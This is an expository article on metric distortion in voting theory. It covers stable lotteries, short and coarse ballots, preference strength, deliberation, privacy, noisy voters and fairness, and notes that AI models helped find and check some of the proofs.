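The mixture's distortion never exceeds 2.5, and Frank found an election where it approaches this bound. There are many voters, each with a different favourite. Just over half of them rank b second and a third, and the rest rank a second and b third. Every voter is 1 unit from a, 1 unit from anyone they prefer to a, and 3 units from everyone else. The average distance is 1 to a, about 2 to b and nearly 3 to each favourite. The maximal lottery elects b, and Integrated Veto elects one of the favourites.

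### Stable lotteries

The lotteries that come closest to the lower bound use a modified version of the game, rather than a mix of two rules. One player names a single candidate and the other draws k candidates. The first player wins only if a random voter prefers the single candidate to all k draws. A **stable k-lottery** is the best lottery for the second player. No single candidate wins against it with probability above 1/(k + 1), because the second player could always draw from the same lottery as the first, and then each of the k + 1 draws would be equally likely to be the voter's favourite.

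A stable k-lottery is a maximal lottery when k = 1 and approaches Random Dictatorship as k grows. If there are two candidates, a and b, and 60% of voters prefer a, a maximal lottery never elects b, Random Dictatorship elects b with probability 40%, and the stable 2-lottery elects b with probability 20%. More generally, the stable 2-lottery elects the candidate preferred by a minority with share s with probability 3s − 1 if s is at least one third, and never if s is smaller.

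We can check the 20% with a property called **stationarity**. If we draw k + 1 candidates from a stable k-lottery and let a random voter pick their favourite, each candidate is picked with the same probability as in the original lottery. Here we draw three candidates. A voter who prefers b picks b unless all three draws are a, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. A voter who prefers a picks b only if all three draws are b, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. So b is picked with probability 0.4 × 0.488 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.2.

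Cai and colleagues used stationarity to find the exact distortion of stable k-lotteries by analyzing one voter at a time. The extra distance for voter v is the expected distance to the winner minus d(v, o). Showing that this is at most 2λ · d(v, o) for every voter would bound the distortion by 1 + 2λ, but the inequality fails for voters located at o, where the right-hand side is zero and the extra distance usually isn't. The proof therefore adds a correction to each voter's extra distance, chosen so that the corrections average to zero.

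1. Take an increasing function Φ of a candidate's distance x from o. The correction for voter v is the expected value of Φ for v's favourite among k + 1 draws, minus its expected value for a single draw. By stationarity, the average correction over all voters is zero.
2. Choose Φ so that its expected value for a single draw exceeds its expected value for the draw nearest to o, out of k + 1, by exactly the average x of a single draw. For this, the slope of Φ at distance t must be 1/(1 − (1 − F(t))^k), where F(t) is the chance that a draw is within t of o.
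3. A voter at o likes best whichever draw is nearest to o. The correction is then minus the average x, and it cancels the extra distance completely.
4. Other voters may rank a candidate who is far from o above a nearer one. For each candidate c, define the gap as x(c) minus the lowest x among c and the candidates that v ranks below c. By the formula for biased metrics, no gap exceeds 2·d(v, o). Let s run from 0 to 1 along v's ranking from worst to best, with each candidate taking up a stretch as long as their probability. Cai and colleagues show that v's corrected extra distance is at most the average over s of the gap at s times (k + 1)s^(k−1) − 1.

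With k = 2, the last factor is 3s − 1, which is positive only when s is above 1/3. The region under its graph there is a triangle with base 2/3 and height 2, so its area is 2/3. The corrected extra distance is therefore at most 2/3 of 2·d(v, o), and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 2/3 = 7/3.

Stable 3-lotteries also have distortion 7/3. For larger k, the distortion rises again, to 2.38 for k = 4 and 2.58 for k = 10, and approaches 3 as k grows.

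An election with many similar candidates besides o shows that 7/3 is exact for k = 2. A quarter of the voters rank o first and are located at o, 2 units from every other candidate. The remaining voters prefer two thirds of the other candidates to o. They are 1 unit from o and from the candidates they prefer to o, and 3 units from the rest. If the other candidates appear in every order equally often in the voters' rankings, a lottery that gives each of them the same chance is stable. The average distance from the voters is 0.75 for o and 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3) = 1.75 for each other candidate, so the distortion is 1.75/0.75 = 7/3.

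This also explains why a second draw helps so much. Voters who rank o above every candidate in the lottery can raise the distortion most, because they can be located exactly at o, which lowers its total distance to voters. They can make up half of the electorate under a maximal lottery, but at most a third under a stable 2-lottery. Larger values of k limit their share further, but give too little weight to voters who rank o only fairly high.

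### From 7/3 to 2.1248

A rule that limits both kinds of voters can therefore do better than any single k. Shah's rule makes the number of draws random, using 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws with fixed probabilities, and has distortion at most 2.1441. It computes a single lottery that must be stable on average over the random number of draws, rather than computing four stable lotteries and choosing one of them at random. Shah also proved that no distribution for the number of draws can bring the distortion down to 2.136.

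For a given voter, a candidate's **rank** is the chance that the voter prefers this candidate to one drawn from the lottery. A stable k-lottery ensures that, for every candidate, the average over voters of rank to the power k is at most 1/(k + 1). Shah's rule replaces the single power with a weighted average of four powers. Cai and colleagues generalised this further by allowing any continuous function g that never decreases as rank increases, and requiring the average of g(rank) over voters to be at most the average of g between 0 and 1.

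They worked out a good g by studying elections in which bad choices of g do poorly. For example, if o is outside the lottery, voters who rank it at the top must count for much more than voters who rank it slightly lower, so g has to rise steeply near 1. They used two other kinds of election, in which candidates at different distances from o compete, one to guide the shape of g at low ranks and the other at high ranks. A computer search then produced a specific g, and an exact check confirmed that the resulting distortion is at most 2.1248.

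This is almost the best that the family can do. The written proof shows that no choice of g gives less than 2.1232, and a computer-checked proof in Lean puts the best value between 2.12465 and 2.12466. Closing the remaining gap to the lower bound of 2.11264 will therefore require a different kind of rule or a higher lower bound. Cai and colleagues suspect that no natural rule will match 2.11264, because the elections that give this bound are so peculiar.

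AI models did much of the mathematics in both papers. Cai and colleagues began with the idea of studying stable k-lotteries. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came up with the voter-by-voter analysis and the potential function Φ, and proved the bound of 7/3. Asked to generalise from powers to other functions, it proved bounds of 2.236 and, after more prompting, 2.137. The researchers spent several weeks understanding and simplifying the argument. GPT-6 Astra later found the optimal value for the family, about 2.12466, with a long argument by cases, and wrote the Lean proof. The researchers accepted a slightly less precise value to get a proof that people can follow, which they simplified with help from several models and wrote themselves. Shah reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found all the proofs in his paper with substantial guidance from him, and that he checked them.

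### Lotteries over two candidates

All these rules may spread the probability over many candidates, including some whom most voters find unacceptable, which makes the outcome hard to explain and audit. Ziyi Cai, D. D. Gao, Prasanna Ramakrishnan and Kangning Wang asked how few candidates a lottery needs to get a distortion below 3. They proved that a fixed number is enough, even with equal probabilities, and conjectured that two would be enough. Jianhao Jia and Bo Peng later showed that 164 equally likely places are enough, some of which may go to the same candidate.

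In November 2026, Seddighin and Seddighin proved in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a lottery over two candidates can beat 3 if their probabilities may differ. Whether two equally likely candidates can beat 3 is still open.

The proven improvement on 3 is positive but extremely small. Reducing its reciprocal to 1 would take at least 4,005 successive natural logarithms. The proof does not optimise this figure, and the real improvement may be far larger. A computer can find the best two-candidate lottery for any set of ballots in a reasonable time.

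However, a lottery over two candidates cannot guarantee a distortion below 7/3. Seddighin and Seddighin credit the main step to an argument by Peters. Suppose the lottery is over a and b, and a fraction α of the voters prefer some third candidate c to both. Suppose also that every voter is 1 unit from c, 1 unit from anyone they prefer to c, and 3 units from anyone they rank below c. The average distance to c is 1, while for a and b it is at least 3α + (1 − α) = 1 + 2α. In some elections, whichever two candidates the rule chooses, at least two thirds of the voters prefer the same third candidate to both, so the ratio is at least 1 + 2(2/3) = 7/3.

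Beating 3 is much easier when some candidate b is the first choice of many voters. Suppose exactly half of the voters rank b first, and call them b's supporters. A weighted version of Plurality Veto then chooses a second candidate, a. Each voter who does not support b gives two points to their favourite, and then every voter, including b's supporters, vetoes one point as usual.

Let S be the supporters' total distance to o and T the other voters' total, so that SC(o) = S + T.

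- **The cost of a.** As with ordinary Plurality Veto, each voter v has a partner u whose point v removed, and d(v, a) ≤ d(v, o) + 2·d(u, o). The partners are all non-supporters, and each is the partner of two voters. So SC(a) ≤ SC(o) + 4T.
- **The cost of b.** As in the proof of the support bound, the distance from b to o is at most twice any supporter's distance to o, and only the other half of the voters can be farther from b than from o, by at most that distance. So SC(b) ≤ SC(o) + 2S.

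If b is bad, its supporters must be far from o, and if a is bad, the other voters must be far from o. Electing b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3 gives S and T equal weight in the bound on the expected extra cost, which is (2/3) · 2S + (1/3) · 4T = (4/3)(S + T). The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 4/3 = 7/3.

With a smaller share r of the first places, the same method gives 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²), which is about 2.85 when r is a quarter and 2.98 when r is a tenth. As r falls to zero, the advantage over 3 disappears, and the lottery may then have to include a candidate whom nobody ranks first, as in the election with ten different favourites and one compromise.

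## What changes when voters reveal less, or more, than a ranking?

Ranking twenty candidates is hard work, and many elections ask for less. New York City uses ballots with five ranks and San Francisco ballots with ten, as Sun and Zhu note in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026). For deterministic rules, short ballots are expensive. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that if a deterministic rule sees only k positions of each ranking, its distortion with m candidates is at least

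2m/k − 1.

With k = 1 the bound is 2m − 1, so no deterministic rule that sees only first choices can guarantee lower distortion than plurality. With twenty candidates and k = 5, the bound is 7.

### What the lower ranks hide

Suppose ten voters each list their top two out of ten candidates. The first voter lists candidates 1 and 2, the second lists 2 and 3, and so on to the tenth, who lists 10 and 1. Every candidate appears on two ballots, so the rule has little basis for choosing its winner, w.

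Eight voters did not list w, so their ballots are consistent with all eight ranking w last. The adversary puts those eight voters and the other nine candidates at one point, w 2 units away, and the two voters who listed w midway between that point and w. The voters' distances to each of the other candidates then sum to 2, while their distances to w sum to 2 + 8 × 2 = 18, nine times as much.

On full ballots, the rule would take the eight last places into account and elect somebody else. The short ballots would be identical if the voters had instead continued the same rotation down to tenth place, but then every candidate would be within a factor of 3 of the optimum, by Munagala and Wang's result on symmetric elections.

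Asking voters about other positions, such as last place, does not help. The adversary can include a candidate so far away that everyone ranks them last, so the answers give no information about the other candidates. This leaves an election with one fewer candidate and one fewer position, where the bound is even higher.

Kempe also adapted Copeland's rule to top-k lists and proved an upper bound of 79m/k. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos reduced this to 6m/k + 1 in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021). The best possible distortion is therefore of order m/k, and it stays below a constant if voters rank a fixed share of the candidates. For lists of two, Sun and Zhu found the exact values:

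| Candidates | First choice only | Top two | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.12 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 39 | 19 | 3 |

With six or more candidates, the worst-case distortion is m − 1 when voters name their top two, roughly half of what it is when they name only one. A simple rule achieves this by electing any candidate with at least half of the first places or, if there is none, the candidate who appears on the most ballots. Each ballot carries two names, so the most-listed candidate is on at least a fraction 2/m of them, and the arrangement above then gives a ratio of at most m − 1. The ratio could also be high if a rival's many first-place voters all stand exactly where the rival does, but it can't exceed 5 in that case because no rival has half of the first places. Sun and Zhu derived and verified their proofs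 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Cleverer questions

Kempe proved a lower bound on distortion that holds for any ballot design, as long as every voter uses the same code and sends b bits in a single round. Under these conditions, a deterministic rule has distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. With 100 candidates and seven bits, enough to name a favourite, the bound is 27.

For each candidate, the proof considers the share of messages that are consistent with that candidate being last, and compares it with a threshold, about 95% in this example. If every candidate's share is at least the threshold, the adversary takes one voter per message and proceeds as before. Otherwise, some candidate x has a smaller share. The adversary then has every voter rank x last, which rules out at least about 5% of the messages, and repeats the argument without x. If this continues until two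 candidates are left, only one message remains, so voters cannot indicate which of the two they prefer.

This bound applies only when every voter is asked the same question. Kempe points out that if each voter in a large electorate compares one randomly chosen pair of candidates, one bit per voter is enough to get close to Copeland's factor of 5. Another option is to ask only some voters for full rankings. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* shows that a random sample of order m/ε² voters gives distortion at most 3 + ε with probability 0.99, however large the electorate is.

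Short ballots hurt lotteries much less. Random Dictatorship has distortion below 3 with first choices alone, and Kempe found a first-choice lottery with distortion 3 − 2/m, which is the best possible. Anshelevich and colleagues report in their survey that when voters rank only their top k candidates and k is below m/2, no lottery can guarantee distortion below 3 − 2/⌊m/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

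With ten candidates and voters who rank only their top two, this lower bound is 2.6. Suppose the candidates are divided into five pairs and a fifth of the voters list each pair. Some pair then has at most a one-in-five chance of containing the winner. That pair and its supporters could all be at the same point, 2 units from every other candidate. Everyone else could be 1 unit from both that pair and their own, and 3 units from the rest. These voters would rank that pair next, but their lists don't show it. The average distance is then 0.8 to that pair, which is optimal, and 2.4 to any other, so the expected ratio is at least 1/5 + 4/5 × 3 = 2.6.

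### Triples instead of pairs

A voting rule may also be limited to a summary of the whole electorate's rankings. What Charikar and colleagues call a **k-tournament rule** uses only the share of voters who rank each group of k candidates in each possible order. Ordinary tournament rules are the case k = 2. Some language model developers collect this kind of data by asking people to rank four to nine responses at a time.

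Pairwise results don't show whether the same voters prefer a to b and a to c. Suppose half of the voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, c, b, a. Every two-way race is a tie, and would still be a tie if b and c swapped places with a and d, so that the rankings were b, a, d, c and c, d, a, b. A lottery based only on pairwise results must therefore use the same probabilities in both elections, and it gives some candidate a chance of at most 1/4. In one of the two elections, that candidate is first for half of the voters and last for the other half. As in the earlier election with 100 tied candidates, each of the others can then have three times that candidate's total distance from the voters, so the expected ratio is at least 1/4 + 3/4 × 3 = 2.5.

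Triples are enough to identify a and d, because in any triple that contains both, each is the favourite of half of the voters and the third candidate is nobody's favourite. A coin toss between a and d has distortion 2.

In general, no lottery based only on comparisons between pairs of candidates can guarantee distortion below 3. Charikar and colleagues showed that a lottery based on triples can do very slightly better. Cai and colleagues then found that stable 2-lotteries, which require only how often each candidate is the favourite in each triple, achieve 7/3. They also proved that no lottery based on triples can do better.

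The election that attains 7/3 for stable 2-lotteries explains this limit. A quarter of the voters rank o first, and the rest rank two thirds of the many other candidates above o. In a triple made up of o and two others, o is ranked first by the first group and by about a ninth of the second, or 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3 of all voters. About four ninths of the second group, also a third of all voters, rank o last. All six orders are therefore about equally common, as they are in triples without o. Since these frequencies don't distinguish any candidate from the others, the lottery has to give at least one of the many candidates a tiny chance, and the adversary can make that candidate o.

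For deterministic rules, using larger groups of candidates gradually compensates for not having full rankings. Charikar and colleagues designed a k-tournament rule whose distortion approaches 3 as the group size k grows, with the excess over 3 shrinking roughly as 1 over the fourth root of k. The rule uses only how often each candidate is the favourite or least favourite in a group, so voters would not have to rank the candidates in between.

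### Saying how strongly

Voters can also reveal more than a ranking, such as the strength of their preferences. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) defines the strength of a preference as the ratio of the voter's distance from the less-liked candidate to their distance from the preferred one.

In the election with two voters who disagree, a's supporter was midway between the candidates and b's supporter was at b. Their strengths are 1 and infinity. A rule that sees these numbers elects b, the better candidate, and the example no longer gives a ratio of 3. To leave the rule without a reason to choose, the adversary must now make the two strengths equal. The worst value is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. With the candidates 2 units apart on a line, a's supporter stands between them and b's supporter stands beyond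 b:

| | Strength | Distance to a | Distance to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who prefers a | 2.41 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Voter who prefers b | 2.41 | 3.41 | 1.41 |
| Social cost | | 4 | 2.83 |

If the rule elects a, the ratio is √2, or about 1.41. Some loss remains because strengths are relative, so they don't show that b's supporter is 1.41 units from their favourite while a's supporter is 0.59 units from theirs.

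Abramowitz and colleagues proved that a suitably weighted vote achieves a distortion of √2 with two candidates. With more candidates, their rule applies such a vote to every pair and elects someone from the uncovered set. The winner therefore either beats the optimal candidate o or beats somebody who beats o. A candidate who beats another has a total distance to the voters at most √2 times the other's, so the distortion is at most √2 × √2 = 2. This is lower than any lottery can guarantee from rankings alone.

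Few voters could report exact ratios. Kempe considers it reasonable to expect them from software agents with mostly economic aims, but much less so from people choosing between politicians. With two candidates, one extra bit from each voter, indicating whether their preference strength exceeds 2.41, lowers the distortion from 3 to 1.83. The corresponding bound for more candidates was about 3.3. That was an improvement in 2019, when the best bound for rankings alone was 4.236, but the bound for rankings is now 3.

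*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies a coarse version of preference intensities for any number of candidates. Voters rank everyone and may mark their preference between two adjacent candidates as strong. A mark means that the voter's distance to the upper candidate is at most a fraction α of the distance to the lower one. With α = 1/2, the lower candidate is at least twice as far away.

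If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee remains 3, because voters may mark nothing. If voters must mark every such gap, a missing mark is also informative, and the guarantee improves to 2.5 if every voter's first mark comes after their second choice, 2.65 if it comes after the third, and 2.86 if it comes after the fourth. A version of Plurality Matching in which voters split their point among their top candidates achieves these guarantees. For example, when the first mark comes after the second choice, the first choice gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.4.

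Even mandatory marks can provide little information. Two voters with opposite rankings of ten candidates and no marks force a ratio of 2.88. Each unmarked step can hide almost a doubling of the distance, so five steps can hide almost a factor of 32. But a rule that ignores the marks can do much worse in elections where they are informative. Abbaszadeh and colleagues show that, with ten candidates, the loss is at least a factor of 2.8, whether marking is voluntary or mandatory.

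### Talking before voting

Voters may also reveal how strong their preferences are by talking to each other. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) models a discussion as a small group that reports preferences based on its members' combined distances to the candidates. If the two voters who disagree talk first, the indifferent one gives way and they report b. In this model, a single discussion among all voters would solve the problem completely, but large groups in practice suffer from conformity and stereotyping, so the model uses many small groups and a moderator who combines their answers.

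If each group reports only its favourite candidate, deliberation does not improve on a distortion of 3. Suppose there are 100 voters, and every possible group of three has its own favourite, who is just under 1 unit from its members and just under 3 units from the other voters. Another candidate, o, is 1 unit from every voter. Each group names its favourite, whose total distance from the voters is about 3 × 1 + 97 × 3 = 294, compared with 100 for o. No group names o, and a rule that elected unnamed candidates might pick one who is arbitrarily far from every voter.

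Deliberation can achieve much lower distortion in special spaces. According to the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues, sequential deliberation, a procedure by Fain and others, has distortion of about 1.218 on median graphs, a class of networks that includes trees and grids.

### Limiting one voter's influence

A rule that gets a lot of information from each ballot may also let a single ballot have a large effect on the outcome. If 100 voters are choosing between a and b and all prefer a, any rule with finite distortion must elect a with certainty, because the voters may all be located exactly at a. Likewise, it must elect b if they all prefer b. If the ballots change from a to b one at a time, a deterministic rule has to switch winners at some point, so one voter determines the whole outcome. A randomized rule can spread the change over all 100 voters, but at least one of them must still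 change b's probability of winning by a percentage point or more.

*Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* (Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) studies how close a good lottery can come to that minimum. Differential privacy requires that replacing one ballot barely changes the probability of any outcome, so the winner's identity reveals little about how any one person voted. No deterministic rule with finite distortion can offer meaningful differential privacy. Sensitivity measures how far the lottery moves in the space when one voter abstains, relative to the average distance to o.

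Random Dictatorship is private, since each voter controls only 1/n of the outcome, but it is also sensitive. Suppose 99 voters are at o and one, who votes for w, is midway between o and w, 1 unit from each. If that last voter abstains, 1/100 of the probability moves 2 units, from w to o, an average shift of 0.02. The average distance to o was 0.01, so the lottery moves by twice the optimal cost. The ratio is the same with a million voters if all but one are at o.

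Sakaue and colleagues propose a rule that draws a short list of candidates at random and then picks one candidate from it. Lists with lower worst-case distortion are exponentially more likely to be drawn. A single ballot barely changes the worst-case distortion of a good list, so the lottery's sensitivity is at most of order (log m + 1)/n, close to the unavoidable 1/n. A variant gives a similar privacy guarantee.

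Both rules keep the distortion below 3 by a fixed margin, but Sakaue and colleagues do not say how large it is, and they give no efficient way to compute the lotteries. The best known lottery without such protection has a distortion of 2.1248. Sakaue and colleagues' lower bounds limit how much protection a rule can offer, but not what distortion it can achieve at the same time, so protecting voters may raise the distortion by much less than the current guarantees suggest.

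## Do the bounds hold up when votes are noisy or the assumptions change?

The bounds so far assume that every ballot ranks the candidates in exact order of distance. Real voters misjudge where candidates stand, or choose carelessly between two who seem similar. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, by Mohak Goyal and Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar, models such errors. Under this model, some rules lose their good guarantees, while others improve.

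### Ballots with random errors

The adversary still places the voters and candidates, but each voter's ballot is now random and independent of the others. The chance that a voter ranks A above B depends only on how many times farther away B is. If r is the distance to B divided by the distance to A, the chance in the main version of the model is

1/(1 + r^(−θ)).

The parameter θ sets how accurate voters are, and their errors disappear as θ grows. A voter twice as far from B as from A ranks A first with probability 0.8 when θ = 2 and 0.94 when θ = 4. A voter equally far from both is equally likely to rank either first, and a voter at the same point as a candidate always ranks that candidate first.

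The **Plackett–Luce model** extends this to whole ballots. The voter fills the ballot from the top, and each remaining candidate gets the next place with probability proportional to 1/distance^θ. For a single pair, this is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are −θ times the logarithm of the distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar use ratios of distances so that doubling every distance leaves the probabilities unchanged. The more common exponential function of distance lacks this property.

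The distortion is now the expected cost of the winner, divided by the cost of o, in the worst arrangement. In very large elections the results are:

| Rule | No errors | θ = 4 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 3.4 | at most 2 |
| Random Dictatorship | 3 | at least of order m^(1/4) | at least of order √m |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least of order m^(1/5) | at least of order m^(1/3) |
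| Borda | 2m − 1 | of order √m | below a constant |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | of order m | of order m |

### Why noise helps Copeland and Borda

A voter barely past the midpoint between o and w gives w a full vote when there are no errors, but that vote is worth only half a vote to w when there are. To get more reliable votes for w, the adversary has to move voters towards w, which increases the total distance from voters to o.

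With θ = 2 and two candidates, o and w, 1 unit apart, the distortion is highest when 58.6% of the voters are between o and w, 0.707 units from o, and the rest are at o. The first group votes for w 85.4% of the time, which gives w half of all votes. The average distance is 0.414 to o and 0.586 to w, a ratio of √2, compared with 3 when voters make no errors. A Copeland winner other than o beats either o or a candidate who beats o, so the distortion is at most √2 × √2 = 2.

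A rule can guarantee the same figures if voters report the exact strength of their preferences. Random errors also reveal some information about strength, because voters with weaker preferences split their votes more evenly. Too much noise hides this information, so the factor for two candidates rises from 1.41 at θ = 2 to 1.46 at θ = 1.2.

In the election where Borda does worst without voter errors, the four voters at o all rank w ahead of x, y and z, although w, x, y and z are at the same point. In the Plackett–Luce model, these voters rank w, x, y and z in random order, so w averages 1.5 points from each voter instead of 3, and o wins easily.

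If θ is above 2, Borda's distortion still grows, in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ). In the bad elections, w is 1 unit from o, and the other m − 2 candidates are at a distant point, t units from o. Nearly all voters are at o. A small share δ of them are t units from o in w's direction, so they are t − 1 units from w and t units from the other candidates. Ignoring constant factors:

- Each distant voter is slightly more likely to rank w above any given distant candidate than to rank o above that candidate. The difference is about 1/t, so w gains about m/t points on o.
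- Each voter at o ranks o first and puts w below any given distant candidate with probability t^(−θ). So o gains about 1 + m·t^(−θ) points on w.

Candidate w wins if δ·m/t exceeds 1 + m·t^(−θ), or equivalently, if δt exceeds t²/m + t^(2 − θ). The cost of w is about 1/(δt) times the cost of o, so the adversary wants δt to be small. If θ is at most 2, the term t^(2 − θ) is at least 1, so this cost ratio stays bounded. If θ is larger, the adversary can choose t = m^(1/θ), which makes both terms equal to m^(2/θ − 1).

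### Why noise hurts rules based on first choices

A single voter's mistakes can give Random Dictatorship high distortion. Suppose 100 rivals share a point 1 unit from o, 999 voters are at o, and the last voter is 0.1 units from o and 0.9 from the rivals. At θ = 2, this voter ranks o above any given rival with probability 98.8%, but with 100 rivals, the chance that the voter ranks one of them first is 55%. The total distance to each rival is 9,999 times the total distance to o. Even though the rule picks this voter with probability only 1/1,000, the expected total distance is 6.5 times the optimum.

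Plurality Veto has the same weakness. Suppose 999 rivals share a point 1 unit from o, 10% of the voters are at that point, and the other 90% are 0.1 units from o. Only 7.5% of the larger group, or less than 7% of the electorate, rank o first, while at least 10% of the electorate rank o last. Candidate o therefore loses all its points, and the winner is a rival with 4.3 times o's cost. Copeland's rule would elect o, who beats each rival with about 89% of the vote.

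A voter's first choice can be wrong if any other candidate is mistakenly ranked on top, so many small chances of error add up, whereas a head-to-head count involves only one pair at a time. Plurality Veto uses first choices, so its distortion guarantee of 3 depends on accurate ballots, although the problem is serious only with a great many candidates.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar plot the bounds numerically against θ for very large electorates, without simulating elections. They allow any random ballots with the right probabilities for each pair, a slightly broader class than Plackett–Luce. For 11 candidates at θ = 2, the formulas behind the plot give at most 2 for Copeland, at least 5 for Random Dictatorship and 12.3 for plurality. At θ = 4, the bounds for Copeland and Random Dictatorship are much closer, at 3.4 and 3.7. As θ increases further and errors become rarer, the bound for Random Dictatorship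 falls towards 3, while the bound for Copeland rises towards 9. The limit of 9 is above Copeland's true distortion of 5 because this proof multiplies the factors for two races.

These results also depend on voters making errors independently, so that the errors nearly cancel in a large head-to-head count. Errors caused by a false rumour that misleads thousands of people would not cancel. The results also assume that voters located exactly at a candidate never err. If these voters could submit any ballot with some small probability, no rule would have finite distortion, because all the voters could be at the optimal candidate o, making the optimal cost 0.

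### Lines and decisive voters

Restricting the metric space can also change the bounds. If voters and candidates are all on a line and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every rival head-to-head. Copeland's rule elects that candidate, so its distortion falls from 5 to 3, the lowest possible for a deterministic rule even on a line.

Anshelevich and Postl found a lottery with distortion 2 on the line, which is also the best possible. With two candidates, it elects each with probability proportional to the square of their number of votes. Suppose a has a share p of the votes and b has the rest. If a is optimal, the support bound puts the cost of b at no more than (1 + p)/(1 − p) times the cost of a. The expected ratio is then at most

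[p² + (1 − p)² · (1 + p)/(1 − p)] / [p² + (1 − p)²] = 1/[p² + (1 − p)²].

If b is optimal, the result is the same. The ratio is at most 2 when the vote is tied and at most 1.47 when it splits 80 to 20. Adding candidates on the line changes little. The total distance is lowest at the median voter and rises in both directions, so only the nearest candidate on each side of that voter can be optimal. The same lottery has distortion 2 for any number of candidates who are all equally far apart, if the voters are located among them. In unrestricted spaces, no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2.11264.

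Many of the worst elections depend on voters who are almost indifferent between their favourite and another candidate. Anshelevich and Postl call voters **α-decisive** if the distance to their first choice is at most α times the distance to their second. Random Dictatorship then has distortion at most 2 + α − 2/n, and no lottery can guarantee less than 1 + α. With α = 1/2, the upper bound is about 2.5 and the lower bound is 1.5. The proof for Random Dictatorship is the same as before, except that the bound on the distance from the drawn voter to their favourite is multiplied by α.

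The survey by Anshelevich and colleagues describes a model by Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin in which voters may abstain if they are nearly indifferent between the candidates or far from both. In the election with two voters who disagree, the worst case disappears if the voter midway between the candidates abstains, because the other voter then elects the better candidate.

### Other ways to judge a winner

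Total distance may not be the right measure of a winner. If we use the median voter's distance instead, the best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee is 5. Anshelevich and Postl lowered this to 4 with a lottery over the uncovered set, and proved that no lottery can guarantee less than 3, even when the voters and candidates all lie on a line.

Goel and colleagues note that every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion at any percentile below the median, so no such rule can protect the voters who are best off. In the election with two equal groups, for example, the adversary can place half of the voters exactly at the losing candidate and the other half midway between the two candidates. The 25th-percentile distance is then 0 to the loser and 1 to the winner, an infinite ratio.

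However, a bound on the total distance also implies a bound for the voters who are worst off. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018) proved in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* that if a rule has distortion D, then for every k, the total distance of the k voters farthest from its winner is at most (D + 2) times the smallest such total for any candidate.

The argument is short when k is at most half the number of voters. Let F be the average distance to the winner w for the k voters farthest from w, and define G the same way for another candidate c.

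1. Take the trip from one of the k voters to c, then to a voter v outside the group, and then to w. Averaging over the group gives F ≤ G + d(v, c) + d(v, w).
2. The voters outside the group are on average at most G from c, because there are at least k of them. So they are on average at least F − 2G from w.
3. The whole electorate is therefore on average at least F − 2G from w and at most G from c. The ratio of the total costs is at least F/G − 2, and it cannot exceed D.

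If the winner w is much farther from a few voters than c is from anyone, w must therefore be quite far from every voter. The difference of 2 is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 99 of 100 voters prefer w to c and are 1 unit from both, while the last voter is 1 unit from c and 3 units from w. The voters' total distance from w is only 2% higher than their total distance from c, but the worst-off voter is three times as far from w as anyone is from c.

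Cai and colleagues state the theorem for every monotone symmetric norm. Such a measure treats all voters alike, never falls when a voter's distance rises, and doubles when all distances double. One example is the square root of the sum of squared distances, which gives extra weight to large distances. The theorem is most useful for rules that nobody had analysed in this way. For example, it extends the guarantee of order log m for instant-runoff voting to these measures. For Copeland it gives a bound of 7, although a direct proof gives 5.

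Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy extended the result to elections with several winners, where each voter's cost is the sum of their distances to all the winners. Repeatedly electing one winner with Copeland's rule and removing that candidate keeps the distortion to at most 5 and the factor for the worst-off voters to at most 7.

### What does the metric assumption rule out?

The proofs never use the distance between two voters or between two candidates on its own. Goel and colleagues showed that a table of voters' costs comes from a metric exactly when no cost is negative and, for all voters v and u and all candidates c and x,

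cost(v, c) ≤ cost(v, x) + cost(u, x) + cost(u, c).

The inequality means that if v and u both like x, and u also likes c, then v cannot dislike c very much. This can fail in real elections. Suppose two voters both like x, one for her economic policy and the other for her views on abortion. A candidate c with the same economic policy but opposite views on abortion may suit the first voter and appal the second. Adding dimensions to the space does not help, because if both voters have a cost of 0 for x, the inequality still forces them to have equal costs for every other candidate.

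The bounds still hold in a weaker form when the inequality is moderately violated. If its right-hand side has to be multiplied by a factor κ for it to hold, the matching proof for Plurality Veto still works and gives a distortion bound of 3κ instead of 3.

Harm may also grow faster than distance if people tolerate small departures from their views but strongly object to large ones. We can calculate the effect by replacing distance with its square in the election with two equal groups. The candidates are 1 unit apart, half of the voters are midway between them, and the other half are 0.207 units from o, on the side away from w.

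| Voters | Squared distance to o | Squared distance to w |
|---|---|---|
| Midway | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.207 beyond o | 0.043 | 1.457 |
| Total for one voter of each kind | 0.293 | 1.707 |

The ratio is 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, instead of 3. If the second group were exactly at o, the ratio would be 5. Moving the group slightly beyond o adds little to the cost of o and much more to the cost of w.

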